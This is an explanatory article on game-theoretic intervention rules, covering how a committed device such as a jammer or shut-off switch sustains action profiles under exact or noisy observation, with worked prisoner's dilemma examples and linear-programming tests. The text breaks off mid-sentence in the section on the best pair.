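# Which action profiles a committed intervention rule can sustain, and how this depends on what is observed

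## What is an intervention rule, and when does it sustain an action profile?

An intervention rule is a plan, fixed and announced to several players before they act, for how a device will react to what it observes about their behaviour. It is meant to change which actions are in the players' interest. Intervention rules are part of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Their present form comes from work on wireless networks published from 2008 onwards. In a typical case, several users share a radio channel. Each user does better by transmitting more, but all of them do badly when everyone transmits all the time. A device that can detect overuse and jam the channel in response may make it better for each user to transmit less. Whether it succeeds depends on what the device can observe, what it can do, and which rule it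 follows.

### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of a list of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. An action profile consists of one action for each player. A player can choose a single action outright (a pure action) or randomise among several with probabilities the player chooses (a mixed action). A profile is mixed if at least one player randomises, and players then compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

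A Nash equilibrium is an action profile from which no player can gain by switching actions while the others keep theirs. It need not be good for any player, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the version below, each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
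| Player 1 plays C | 3, 3 | 0.5, 4 |
| Player 1 plays D | 4, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0.5 against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does. Any mixed action that gives C positive probability also does worse than D. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (D,D), which gives each player 1, while (C,C) would give each player 3.

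### Jamming, dropping and interfering

*Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* (Park and van der Schaar, 2008) studies this problem on a shared channel divided into time slots. A packet gets through only if nobody else transmits in the same slot. Each user chooses a probability of transmitting. A user loses nothing by transmitting, so transmitting in every slot is never worse for that user than transmitting less often. But if all users transmit in every slot, no packet gets through. The paper adds a manager who can also transmit, and who announces a formula that sets the manager's transmission probability based on the probabilities the users choose.

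In their main formula, the manager jams with a probability equal to the sum of the users' proportional excesses over their targets, cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose two users each have a target transmission probability of one half. At the target, the manager doesn't jam, and each user gets a packet through in a quarter of the slots. Without jamming, a user who moved up to three quarters would succeed in 3/8 of the slots. But that user is now 50% over target, so the manager jams half the slots and the user's success rate falls to 3/16. The punishment remains only a threat while every user keeps to the target, but once one user exceeds it, the jamming affects all users, including those who comply.

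Other devices of the period acted by different physical means. Gai, Liu and Krishnamachari (2011), in *A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues*, studied a server that drops incoming packets at random, with a probability that depends only on the total arrival rate, so it does not need to observe how much each user sends. A rule that drops everything above a threshold and nothing below it creates infinitely many undesirable equilibria, while a drop probability that rises linearly gives a single equilibrium, which can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum total welfare. Xiao, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Intervention in Power Control Games With Selfish Users*, studied a device that transmits power to interfere with reception when users transmit too strongly. Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Designing Incentive Schemes Based on Intervention*, studied a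 device that observes for a while which slots are idle and which are busy, and must infer from this whether any user has been transmitting too often.

These devices differ in their monitoring technology and their intervention capability, which the general theory treats separately. The monitoring technology determines what information a device can get about the players' actions. The intervention capability is the set of responses available to the device.

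### The model in its order of moves

The general model appears in Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications*. It has N players, a manager and a device, and events run in this order:

1. The manager chooses an intervention rule f and announces it.
2. The players, knowing f, choose their actions simultaneously. Chance resolves any randomising, which leaves a pure action profile a.
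3. A signal y arises with probability ρ(y|a), and the device observes it.
4. The device takes an action a₀ with probability f(a₀|y).

The manager does nothing after the first step. The model assumes that the manager can bind itself in this way, for instance by building the rule into the device as a protocol, and that the players know the rule. Park and van der Schaar (2008) write that players might learn the rule from a standard protocol, an announcement, or experience with the same rule over many rounds. They warn that learning from experience may take a long time and may fail if players experiment too little.

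The monitoring technology consists of the set of possible signals and the probabilities ρ. Under exact observation, the signal is the realised pure action profile, so the device observes the action a randomising player took but not the probabilities used to choose it. Under noisy observation, the signal does not always reveal the profile, and the same signal may follow both good and bad behaviour.

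Let u_i(a₀, a, y) be player i's payoff when the device does a₀, the players do a and the signal is y. The player has to choose before the signal arrives, so what counts is the expected payoff under the rule:

v_i(f, a) = Σ u_i(a₀, a, y) · f(a₀|y) · ρ(y|a), summed over all signals y and all device actions a₀.

In this formula, a player's action affects the payoff directly through u_i and indirectly through ρ, by changing the probabilities of the signals and therefore the device's likely response. A rule can influence the player's choice only through the indirect effect. For a mixed profile α, we also average v_i over the pure profiles that α can produce.

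Once f is in force, the numbers v_i(f, a) define an ordinary game among the players, the induced game. The central definition follows directly. A rule f sustains an action profile α* if α* is a Nash equilibrium of the induced game, that is, if

v_i(f, α*) ≥ v_i(f, α_i, α*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative action α_i,

where α*₋ᵢ stands for what the players other than i do at α*. A profile is sustainable if at least one rule sustains it. A rule together with a profile that it sustains forms an attainable pair. The manager has an expected payoff too, v₀(f, α), which can express efficiency, fairness or simple self-interest. An intervention equilibrium is an attainable pair that gives the manager at least as much as any other attainable pair. When the numbers of actions and signals are finite, one always exists.

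The definition requires only that no single player gain by deviating alone. The profile need not be the only equilibrium of the induced game, and often it is not. Under the jamming rule of 2008, for example, the collapse in which everyone transmits all the time remains an equilibrium, because a user gains nothing by transmitting less when another user already occupies every slot.

Park and van der Schaar deal with this by having the manager recommend the intended profile along with the rule. Since no player gains by being the only one to depart from the recommendation, it may serve as a focal point, an outcome that players expect one another to pick because it stands out. This is an assumption about how people coordinate, not a mathematical result. Their earlier paper, *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users* (2010), also defines a stricter notion, under which a rule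 "strongly supports" a profile only if the profile is the unique equilibrium. It mentions a cautious manager who would judge each rule by its worst equilibrium. Most of the theory nevertheless uses the more permissive definition.

### Committing to a rule and committing to an action

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action, and the followers observe it and respond. The manager of an intervention game also moves first, but it commits to a rule for reacting to signals. Committing to an action is the special case in which the device does the same thing after every signal, as Park and van der Schaar point out, so the freedom to choose a rule can never hurt the manager.

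How much it can help is plain from a small example in Averboukh (2014), in *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*. A leader picks a number u₀ and a follower picks a number u₁, both between −1 and 1. The leader receives u₀ − u₁ and the follower u₀ + u₁. If the leader commits to a number, the follower answers with 1 whatever that number is. The leader's best choice is then also 1, for a payoff of 0. Suppose the leader instead announces: 1 if the follower plays −1, and −1 if the follower plays anything else. Now the follower gets 0 from playing −1 and at most 0 from any other choice, so −1 is a best reply, and the leader receives 2. (The follower is in fact indifferent between −1 and 1 here. Averboukh's solution concept settles the tie in the leader's favour, much as intervention equilibrium lets the manager have its preferred equilibrium.)

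If the manager of the shared channel commits to transmitting with a fixed probability, the channel gets worse for every user by the same proportion, so always transmitting remains as attractive as before. Users have a reason to transmit less only if the manager's response varies with their behaviour.

Control theorists study the same kind of commitment under the name of inverse or reverse Stackelberg games. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the leader likewise commits to a policy that maps the agents' actions to payments, rather than to a single action. Intervention games mainly add the signal. Averboukh's leader reacts to the followers' actual strategies, whereas a device may have to react to imperfect evidence of them. Economists call the resulting difficulty moral hazard. It differs from adverse selection, in which the manager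 does not know the players' preferences. The basic intervention model assumes that the manager knows them.

### Shutting off and charging

Pricing also makes consequences depend on behaviour, so Park and van der Schaar treat it as a special class of intervention in which the device's action is to collect money. *Designing Information Revelation and Intervention with an Application to Flow Control* (2012) distinguishes intervention, which operates inside the system, from pricing, which operates outside it. A user may find a way not to pay a bill, but cannot escape jamming on a channel they want to use.

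Payments are more flexible than an intervention device. In the model of Vasileiou and colleagues, payments add to each agent's costs, so a planner who knows those costs can always make the desired profile an equilibrium by setting a charge whose slope cancels the agent's own marginal cost at the target. A device may be unable to sustain that profile because its capability is limited.

The main argument on the other side is that the planner needs to know those costs. Park and van der Schaar show that if a network charges each user in proportion to data rate, holding users at a target requires a price equal to the marginal value of data to each user at that point, which is private and hard to measure. Jamming acts on the data rate itself, so a user will comply if deviating would leave them with a lower rate, however steeply their satisfaction rises with the rate. This argument seems convincing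 when observation is exact, but it weakens when signals are noisy. A player must then choose between gambles, such as a high rate that the device will probably cut and a moderate rate that it will probably leave alone, so the planner again needs to know how much more the player values the high rate.

*Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (Canzian, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) compared pricing with intervention on a shared channel like the one above, restricting both to linear rules. With exact observation, intervention reached the maximum total welfare. Pricing also led to efficient use of the channel, but welfare was lower because the payments came out of the users' utilities. The comparison gives no credit for the money collected, so a manager who valued the revenue would see a smaller loss, or none. When observation was noisy and both the designer and the users understood this, intervention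 did better with few users, and pricing did better above some threshold number.

### A device for the prisoner's dilemma

We now add a device to the two-player game from the beginning. The device can either leave the payoffs alone or shut everything off, which gives both players 0. It cannot single out a defector. It observes a signal that is either "good" or "bad", with the following probabilities.

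| Players' actions | Probability of "good" | Probability of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both defect | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The manager's payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs. Park and van der Schaar analyse a closely related game with two users, two levels of usage and a gatekeeper that can stop the service. The signal in their game is the quality of the service, which enters the users' payoffs directly, whereas the signal in this game affects payoffs only through the device's action.

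A rule for this device comes down to two numbers. Let s be the probability of leaving the payoffs alone after a good signal, and t the same probability after a bad one. Since a shut-off pays nothing, the general formula for expected payoffs reduces to the original payoff times the chance that the device leaves it alone:

v_i(f, a) = [ρ(good|a) · s + ρ(bad|a) · t] · (player i's payoff in the original table).

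Suppose s = 1 and t = 0.5, so the device never acts after a good signal and acts with probability 0.5 after a bad one. If both players cooperate, they keep their payoffs with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. This probability falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 if one player defects, and to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if both do. Multiplying the payoffs in each cell of the original table by the matching probability gives the induced game.

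| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2.85, 2.85 | 0.35, 2.80 |
| Player 1 plays D | 2.80, 0.35 | 0.55, 0.55 |

A player who expects the other to cooperate now has an expected payoff of 2.85 from cooperating and 2.80 from defecting. No mixture of the two actions can beat the better of them, and the game is symmetric, so the rule sustains (C,C) as a Nash equilibrium of the induced game, though by a margin of only 0.05. Defection still raises the payoff by a third when the device doesn't intervene, but it also cuts the chance of keeping that payoff from 95% to 70%, which slightly outweighs the gain. Even when both players cooperate, a bad signal occurs 10% of the time and the device intervenes after half of those signals, which lowers each player's expected payoff by 0.15.

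(D,D) is also an equilibrium of the induced game, because a player facing a defector gets 0.55 from defecting and 0.35 from cooperating. If the players settled there, they would do worse than with no device, and the manager relies on its recommendation to steer them to (C,C).

The same game shows why the device must respond to the signal. If s = t, the device ignores the signal and scales every payoff in the original table by the same factor, so defection stays dominant unless that factor is zero. If s = t = 0, nobody receives anything, so no player can gain by deviating and every profile is a Nash equilibrium. A profile is trivially sustained if the only rules that can sustain it leave every player with nothing, whatever anyone does.

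The rule with s = 1 and t = 0.5 forms an attainable pair with (C,C), but the pair is not an intervention equilibrium because the manager can raise the average payoff by being slightly more lenient. At t = 0.52, cooperating against a cooperator still yields more than defecting (2.856 against 2.848), and the average payoff at (C,C) is higher than at t = 0.5. At t = 0.6, defecting yields 3.04 against 2.88 for cooperating, so (C,C) is no longer an equilibrium.

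## How can one test whether a given profile is sustainable?

Trying out values of t is enough to find a rule that sustains (C,C), but it cannot show that every rule fails for some other profile, because even this simple device has infinitely many rules. Linear programming can do both. A linear programme is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities and, if desired, maximise a linear expression. Standard software either finds such numbers or proves that none exist.

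### Incentive constraints are linear in the rule

Once the target α* is fixed, the only unknowns are the probabilities f(a₀|y), one for each device action after each signal. The formula for v_i multiplies each of them by known numbers and adds up the results, so expected payoffs are linear in f. Let

g_i(a_i, f) = v_i(f, a_i, α*₋ᵢ) − v_i(f, α*)

be player i's gain from switching to the pure action a_i under rule f. The rule sustains α* if all these gains are zero or negative. Mixed deviations need no inequality of their own, since the gain from a mixture is an average of the gains from the actions in it. With three players who have four actions each, ten signals and two device actions, the test has 20 unknowns and 12 incentive constraints, plus the requirement that the device's probabilities after each signal be non-negative and sum to one. That is a tiny problem for a computer. (If the manager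 also wants to choose the target, the constraints contain products of f and α, and the problem is no longer linear.)

For (C,C) in the prisoner's dilemma with the noisy signal, both players have the same constraint:

3(0.9s + 0.1t) ≥ 4(0.4s + 0.6t), which simplifies to t ≤ (11/21)s, or about 0.52s.

When there is only one constraint, one can do the test by hand. Park and van der Schaar do this for the device that listens for idle and busy slots before setting how much it jams. In their example, five users transmit with probability 0.2 if they comply and 0.8 if they defect, over a period of 100 slots. The strongest rule jams fully after every observation for which jamming harms a defector more than a complier, and never otherwise. If this rule does not deter defection, no other rule will.

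The device can sustain compliance if it listens for between 2 and 20 slots, but not if it listens for 1 slot or for 21 or more. With 1 slot it falls just short, because defecting raises a user's throughput by 0.2458 packets per slot and the harshest useful rule lowers it by 0.2433. With long listening periods, jamming starts too late. A defector gets about 8.2 packets through in the first 25 slots, as many as a complier gets through in all 100, so a device that starts jamming after that could not deter defection even if it identified it perfectly. Noise lowers the limit from 25 slots to 20.

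### Sustaining a profile by destroying everything

If a device can shut everything off, every profile passes the test, whatever the device observes, because no player can gain by deviating when all payoffs are zero. For such a device, it is more useful to test whether it can sustain the profile at a positive payoff. One can do this by having the linear programme maximise the sum of the players' expected payoffs at the target and checking whether the maximum is above zero.

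There is a shortcut for (C,C) in the two-player game. Let k_y be the probability that the device leaves the payoffs alone after signal y. The incentive constraint is

Σ k_y · [3ρ(y|C,C) − 4ρ(y|D,C)] ≥ 0, summed over all signals y.

If every bracket is negative, the constraint forces every k_y to zero. If at least one bracket is zero or positive, the device can satisfy the constraint by not intervening after that signal and setting k_y to zero after every other signal. So (C,C) is sustainable at a positive payoff exactly when some signal is at least 4/3 times as likely under mutual cooperation as when one player defects. The threshold 4/3 is the ratio of the defector's payoff to the cooperator's. The good signal is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely, well above 4/3, so (C,C) is sustainable.

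The margin can be much smaller. In the gatekeeper game of Park and van der Schaar, a user's payoff from heavy use is 1.19 times that from light use at the same service quality, and the chance of high quality is 0.8 when one of the two users chooses heavy use. Light use by both is sustainable at a positive payoff only if it gives high quality with a probability of at least 0.8 × 1.19 = 0.952. Park and van der Schaar compute results for probabilities of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96, and only 0.96 is high enough. At 0.90 and 0.94, the gatekeeper can hold both users to light use only by destroying all payoffs.

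### The dual test

One can prove that a profile is sustainable by giving a rule that sustains it. If no such rule exists, a suitable set of weights on the players' deviations is a compact proof of that.

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) derives a test from an imaginary game. Adapted to intervention rules, the game has a manager, who picks the rule f, and an opponent, who picks non-negative weights λ_i(a_i), summing to one, on the players' possible deviations. The manager pays the opponent the weighted sum of deviation gains, Σ λ_i(a_i) · g_i(a_i, f).

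Suppose the manager moves first and chooses f. The opponent can always get zero by having the players stay at the target. It can get more only if f doesn't sustain the target, in which case it puts all the weight on a profitable deviation. The profile is therefore sustainable exactly when the value of this game, meaning the opponent's payoff when both sides play optimally, is zero.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a game of this kind the order of moves makes no difference to the value:

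min over f of max over λ of Σ λ_i(a_i) · g_i(a_i, f) = max over λ of min over f of Σ λ_i(a_i) · g_i(a_i, f).

On the right-hand side, the opponent chooses the weights first and the manager can then choose a rule to suit them. This gives the dual test, under which a target is sustainable exactly when, for every set of non-negative weights on the players' deviations, some rule makes the weighted sum of deviation gains zero or less. The test allows a different rule for each set of weights, but the theorem guarantees that if a target passes, a single rule keeps the sum at zero or less for all of them.

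For given weights, one can easily find the best rule by choosing, for each signal separately, the device action that lowers the weighted sum most. If the sum is positive under every rule for even one set of weights, the target is not sustainable.

Take the profile (C,D) in the two-player game with the noisy signal. Player 1 cooperates for a payoff of 0.5 and could defect for 1. Player 2 defects for 4 and could cooperate for 3. After multiplying by the chances that the device leaves the payoffs alone, their gains from switching are

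g₁ = (0.1s + 0.9t) − 0.5(0.4s + 0.6t) = 0.6t − 0.1s

g₂ = 3(0.9s + 0.1t) − 4(0.4s + 0.6t) = 1.1s − 2.1t.

Deterring either player alone would be easy, since setting t = 0 makes g₁ negative and setting t = s makes g₂ negative. But weighting player 1's deviation by 5 and player 2's by 1 gives 5g₁ + g₂ = 0.6s + 0.9t, which is positive unless s and t are both zero. Only a complete shut-off sustains (C,D), so the device sustains it trivially. The same result follows directly from the two constraints, because player 1 will cooperate only if t is at most s/6, and player 2 will defect only if t is at least 0.52s.

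### Deviations that leave no trace in the signal

A shut-off scales payoffs down. Many other punishments, such as fines, subtract an amount instead, and for them the test takes a form that says more about information. Suppose that after signal y the device subtracts z_i(y) from player i's payoff, that it can choose these amounts separately for each player, and that they have no upper limit. Let d_i(a_i) be player i's gain from switching to a_i when there is no device. The punishments deter this switch if they rise by at least as much in expectation:

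Σ z_i(y) · [ρ(y|a_i, α*₋ᵢ) − ρ(y|α*)] ≥ d_i(a_i), summed over all signals y.

A deviation, pure or mixed, is undetectable if every signal has the same probability under it as under the target profile. A profile is sustainable exactly when no player has a deviation that is both profitable and undetectable.

Half of this is immediate, because an undetectable deviation leaves the expected punishment unchanged under every rule. If such a deviation is profitable without the device, it is still profitable with it.

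The other half follows from Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities. It says that if a system of inequalities has no solution, then some non-negative weights combine the inequalities into a plain contradiction, with zero on the larger side and a positive number on the smaller. Apply this to player i's constraints, of which there is one for each action a_i. If no punishments z_i satisfy them all, there are weights λ_i(a_i) ≥ 0 such that

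The two conditions are Σ λ_i(a_i) · [ρ(y|a_i, α*₋ᵢ) − ρ(y|α*)] = 0 for every signal y, and Σ λ_i(a_i) · d_i(a_i) > 0, where both sums are over player i's actions.

The weights cannot all be zero, or the second sum would be zero too. Dividing them by their total gives probabilities, which define a mixed deviation. The first condition then means that this deviation is undetectable, and the second that it is profitable. So if player i has no such deviation, suitable punishments exist. Some of the z_i(y) may be negative, but adding a large enough constant to all of them makes them nonnegative without affecting incentives, since it lowers the player's payoff by the same amount whatever the player does. Repeating the argument for each player completes the proof. Rahman proves the same equivalence for payments that depend only on the signals.

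Rahman's main example involves a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working costs Friday 1. The signal reveals whether Friday worked if Robinson monitors, but is equally likely to be good or bad if Robinson rests. The profile in which Robinson rests and Friday works therefore cannot be sustained, because Friday could shirk and save the cost of working without affecting the signal. If Robinson monitors with some small probability σ, shirking lowers the chance of a good signal by σ, and a reward of 1/σ for a good signal is just enough to keep Friday working. This reward grows without bound as σ shrinks, so sustaining arbitrarily small values of σ requires the assumption that punishments have no limit.

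When punishments do have a limit P, the most a rule can do against one deviation is to impose P after every signal that the deviation makes more likely. If the deviation shifts a total probability D from some signals to others, this raises the expected punishment by P × D. By the dual test, the profile is sustainable exactly when every deviation, including every mixed one, gains the player no more than its own P × D. (Rahman states an equivalent bound for payments between −z and z.) In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting from (C,C) raises a player's payoff by 1 and shifts a probability of 0.5 from the good signal to the bad one, so the device must be able to subtract at least 2.

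Mixed deviations matter for detection even though the incentive constraints involve only pure ones. In another of Rahman's examples, Bob has three actions, L, M and R. When the other player, Ann, plays a particular action, the probability of a good signal is one after L, zero after M and one half after R. The manager wants Bob to play R. Switching to L or to M is easy to detect, but tossing a fair coin between them produces the same signal probabilities as R. Suppose L and M each give Bob a payoff 1 higher than R does. To deter L, the punishment after a good signal must exceed the average of the two punishments by at least 1. To deter M, the punishment after a bad signal must also exceed that average by at least 1. No punishments can deter both, because two numbers cannot both exceed their average.

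Rahman's solution is to give Ann her instructions in secret and make Bob's payment depend on them. When Ann plays her other action, copying R takes a mixture of one third and two thirds, so Bob no longer knows which mixture would go unnoticed. *Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) also relies on a mediator who uses different behaviour to expose different deviations. An intervention rule that responds only to a signal of this kind cannot depend on secret instructions.

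Some devices that do more than subtract can deter undetectable deviations. For example, a router that caps everyone's data rate at the target needs no signal. Other such devices may be too weak to deter a deviation even when they detect it perfectly.

A manager who doesn't know the players' payoffs can use a stricter test that depends only on the monitoring technology. Obara and Rahman (2006) state it geometrically in *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*. The signal probabilities at the target profile form a point, and each of a player's other actions gives another point. If the target's point lies outside the smallest convex region containing the others, no mixture of the player's other actions can produce the same signal probabilities. When this holds for every player, suitable payments can enforce the profile whatever the payoffs are. When payoffs are known, the condition is often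 stricter than necessary, because an undetectable deviation does no harm if it is unprofitable.

### One punishment for everybody

Most devices in the intervention literature, like the jammer, cannot target individuals. Suppose the device subtracts the same amount z(y) from every player's payoff. The players' constraints then share the same unknowns, so Farkas' lemma must be applied to all of them together, and the weights can combine deviations by different players. A profile is sustainable exactly when every weighted combination of deviations whose effects on the signal cancel out has a total gain of zero or less.

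In (C,D), player 1's switch to defection gains 0.5 and raises the probability of a bad signal from 0.6 to 0.9. Player 2's switch to cooperation loses 1 and lowers that probability from 0.6 to 0.1. Weights of 5 and 3 make the effects on the probability cancel, because 5 × 0.3 = 3 × 0.5. The weighted gain is 5 × 0.5 − 3 × 1 = −0.5, which is negative, so a shared fine can sustain the profile. Any fine between 1.67 and 2 after a bad signal does so. A smaller fine doesn't deter player 1 from defecting, and a larger one makes player 2 prefer to cooperate.

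A small change in the payoffs can close that window. If the payoff from defecting against a cooperator were 3.5 instead of 4, the weighted gain would be 5 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 1, and no shared fine would work. Separate fines would still work, since the device could fine player 1 alone. The shut-off device fails on (C,D) even with the original payoffs, because it lowers player 2's payoff by 4 and player 1's by only 0.5, when the larger loss needs to fall on player 1.

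Economists have mostly studied a different restriction, in partnerships where the members share their joint output and no money may leave the group. One member's fine is then another member's income. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, prove the corresponding test, again from a result on systems of linear inequalities. Take any weights for which every member's deviations change the signal probabilities in the same way. A budget-balanced scheme exists exactly when the total weighted gain is then never positive. (They assume that the profile produces a non-negative surplus.)

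A shared punishment can fail when deviations by different players have opposite effects on the signal, and a balanced budget can fail when they have the same effect. The profile (C,C) illustrates the second problem, because a defection by either player raises the probability of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.6. Each player must expect to be at least 2 worse off after a bad signal than after a good one, and transfers between the two players cannot achieve this for both. Fining each player 2 after a bad signal can.

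This is the point of the group penalties that Bengt Holmström proposed in 1982, which, as Rahman describes them, pay everyone when output is good and no one when it is bad. They work without knowing who shirked, but someone outside the group has to take the money. An intervention device also doesn't need to identify the culprit, because it destroys payoffs instead of passing them on. Under noisy observation, however, it destroys payoffs even when nobody has deviated.

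A group that must balance its budget needs more information, though it still needn't be able to identify the culprit. According to Rahman and Obara, it must be able to identify someone as innocent, who can then receive the fines. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe four partners whose outcome has two independent parts, one depending on partners 1 and 2 and the other on partners 3 and 4. If the first part goes wrong, it may be impossible to tell whether 1 or 2 was responsible, but it was not 3 or 4. If the outcome instead depends only on the sum of everyone's actions, as with contributions to a public good, typically anyone could have caused a shortfall. Obara and Rahman point out that requiring one identifiable innocent is weaker than pairwise full rank, a standard condition for repeated games under which the deviations of any two players must be distinguishable. Their general condition,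 which allows secret instructions, is also weaker than the one Kandori and Matsushima used in 1998.

Limits on the size of payments matter in partnerships too. Legros and Matsushima (1991), in *Efficiency in partnerships*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for efficiency when output is random. They find that if the partners' liability is limited, only the average limit matters, not how it is divided among them. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, show that many partnerships can at least come close to efficiency if one partner takes an inefficient action with a small probability. How close depends on how much liability the partners can bear.

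### The pure profiles under four kinds of observation

The table applies the test to the prisoner's dilemma with the shut-off device. "Yes" means some rule sustains the profile at a positive payoff, and "no" means only a complete shut-off sustains it.

| What the device observes | (C,C) | (C,D) and (D,C) | (D,D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Yes |
| The noisy good or bad signal | Yes, if t ≤ 0.52s | No | Yes, if t ≥ s/6 |
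| The exact number of defectors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who defected | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With no signal, s and t must be equal, so defection stays dominant. With the noisy signal, the condition for (D,D) comes from comparing 0.1s + 0.9t for defecting with 0.5(0.4s + 0.6t) for cooperating. A device that never intervenes satisfies this condition.

If the device can count defectors, it sustains (C,C) by shutting everything off whenever anyone defects, so that a defector gets 0 instead of 3. It sustains (D,D) by doing nothing. For (C,D), it shuts everything off only when both players defect. Under this rule, player 1 gets 0.5 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, and player 2 gets 4 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. The profile is therefore sustainable, although a manager who cares about the average payoff would prefer (C,C), where the average is 3 rather than 2.25.

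In this game, knowing who defected adds nothing to knowing how many did. A player who deviates alone from a pure profile always changes the number of defectors, and the device couldn't target the defector anyway. Unlike the noisy signal, the count separates the two deviations from (C,D), since there are two defectors if player 1 switches and none if player 2 does. The device can shut everything off in the first case and leave the payoffs unchanged in the second. With only a good and a bad signal, any rule that punishes bad signals enough to keep player 1 cooperating also makes player 2 want to cooperate.

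## What can be sustained when the device sees every action exactly?

If the signal is the action profile itself, the device can punish a deviation without ever punishing players who comply. A target can then be tested by checking only the harshest rule the device can carry out, instead of solving a linear programme. This holds for pure targets, but not in general for mixed ones.

### The harshest rule for a target

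Since the signal carries no information beyond the profile, we can write player i's payoff as u_i(a₀, a), where a₀ is the device's action and a is the players' action profile. We assume that one of the device's actions, "do nothing", is at least as good as any other for every player and for the manager, whatever the players do. Jamming, dropping packets and shutting off fit this assumption because they only lower payoffs. We write u_i(none, a) for player i's payoff when the device does nothing.

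The extreme intervention rule with target a* then works as follows:

- If the players choose a*, the device does nothing.
- If exactly one player has departed from a*, the device takes whichever action gives that player the lowest payoff.
- If two or more players have departed from a*, the device does nothing.

Park and van der Schaar prove that a pure profile is sustainable if and only if its own extreme rule sustains it. The "if" part is immediate. For the other part, suppose that some rule f sustains a*, and consider player i's switch to another action a_i. Then

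u_i(none, a*) ≥ u_i(f(a*), a*) ≥ u_i(f(a_i, a*₋ᵢ), a_i, a*₋ᵢ) ≥ min over a₀ of u_i(a₀, a_i, a*₋ᵢ).

The first inequality holds because doing nothing is best for the player, and the second because f sustains a*. The third holds because no rule can leave the deviator with less than the device's worst action does. The left end of the chain is the player's payoff from complying under the extreme rule, and the right end is the payoff from deviating under it, so the extreme rule sustains a* too. The argument also covers rules that randomise, since the average payoff over device actions lies between the best and the worst.

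The test for a pure target is therefore a list of comparisons. The profile a* is sustainable exactly when

u_i(none, a*) ≥ min over a₀ of u_i(a₀, a_i, a*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every other action a_i.

Gentler rules often sustain the same profile. The extreme rule is useful because if it cannot sustain a profile, no other rule can. Optimal penal codes serve a similar purpose in repeated games.

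### What the assumption buys

Averboukh derives a similar test without assuming that doing nothing is best for everyone. It requires each follower's payoff at the target to be at least the highest payoff the follower could secure if the leader acted to keep that payoff as low as possible. But the payoff at the target now depends on the leader's action there, so the test must be applied to pairs of a leader's action and a profile, not just to profiles.

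A variant of the prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose the device must give a bonus of 3 to one of the two players, so that no device action is best for both. If it always gives the bonus to player 1 at (C,C), player 2 gets 3 there and can get 4 by defecting, even without the bonus. Always giving it to player 2 fails for the same reason. If the device instead tosses a coin at (C,C), each player expects 4.5, and a lone defector who forfeits the bonus gets only 4, so the coin toss sustains (C,C). Randomizing like this is unnecessary when doing nothing is best for everyone.

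The proof of the test uses only the part of the assumption about the players. The part about the manager matters for choosing the best pair. For example, a manager that keeps the fines it collects may prefer a pair in which players pay fines.

### One punishment for all, or one aimed at the deviator

In 2010, Park and van der Schaar assumed in addition that one device action is the worst for every player at every profile, and had the device take that action at every profile except the target. This rule suits a jammer, which hurts every player at once, but not a device that can cancel only one player's payoff at a time, because the action that is worst for player 1 does no harm to player 2. The aimed rule, which punishes the player who deviated, works for such a device, but the device must know who deviated, not just that someone did.

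Where both rules apply, they sustain the same profiles, but they differ in what happens after several players deviate. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shut-off device and the target (C,C), if both players defect, the blunt rule gives them 0 each, while the aimed rule leaves them with 1 each. (D,D) remains an equilibrium under both rules, because if one player goes back to cooperating, the other becomes a lone defector and the device shuts everything off.

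A more lenient rule removes this unwanted equilibrium. Suppose the device always shuts everything off when both players defect, but does so only half the time when one of them does. The induced game is then:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 3, 3 | 0.25, 2 |
| Player 1 plays D | 2, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so (C,C) is the only equilibrium. The extreme rule doesn't achieve this because it takes away even the small payoff a player would get from cooperating with a defector.

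The same problem arises in the power-control game of Xiao and colleagues, where everyone transmitting at full power remains an equilibrium under every extreme rule in its blunt form. The linear rules they study can make the target the only equilibrium, but the intervention power they show to be enough for this is generally higher than the power needed to sustain the target.

*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) gives an example in which making an outcome the only equilibrium requires a much larger penalty than sustaining it as one. Two suspects each serve one year if neither confesses and five years if both do. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Before the interrogation, they sign a contract that adds time to the sentence of anyone who confesses. One extra year is enough to sustain mutual silence, because a lone confessor saves only one year.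 But a suspect who expects the other to confess saves five years by confessing too, so the penalty must exceed five years to make silence the better choice in every case. Fligler sets it at six, so neither suspect confesses and neither serves the extra time.

### The best pair and the unused threat

The manager can now choose a target without searching through rules. Let E* be the set of sustainable pure profiles. Park and van der Schaar show that, when only pure profiles are allowed, a profile a* and its extreme rule form an intervention equilibrium exactly when a* maximizes u₀(none, a) over E*.

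The reason is short. Take any attainable pair (f, a). Then a belongs to E*, and the manager's payoff from the pair is

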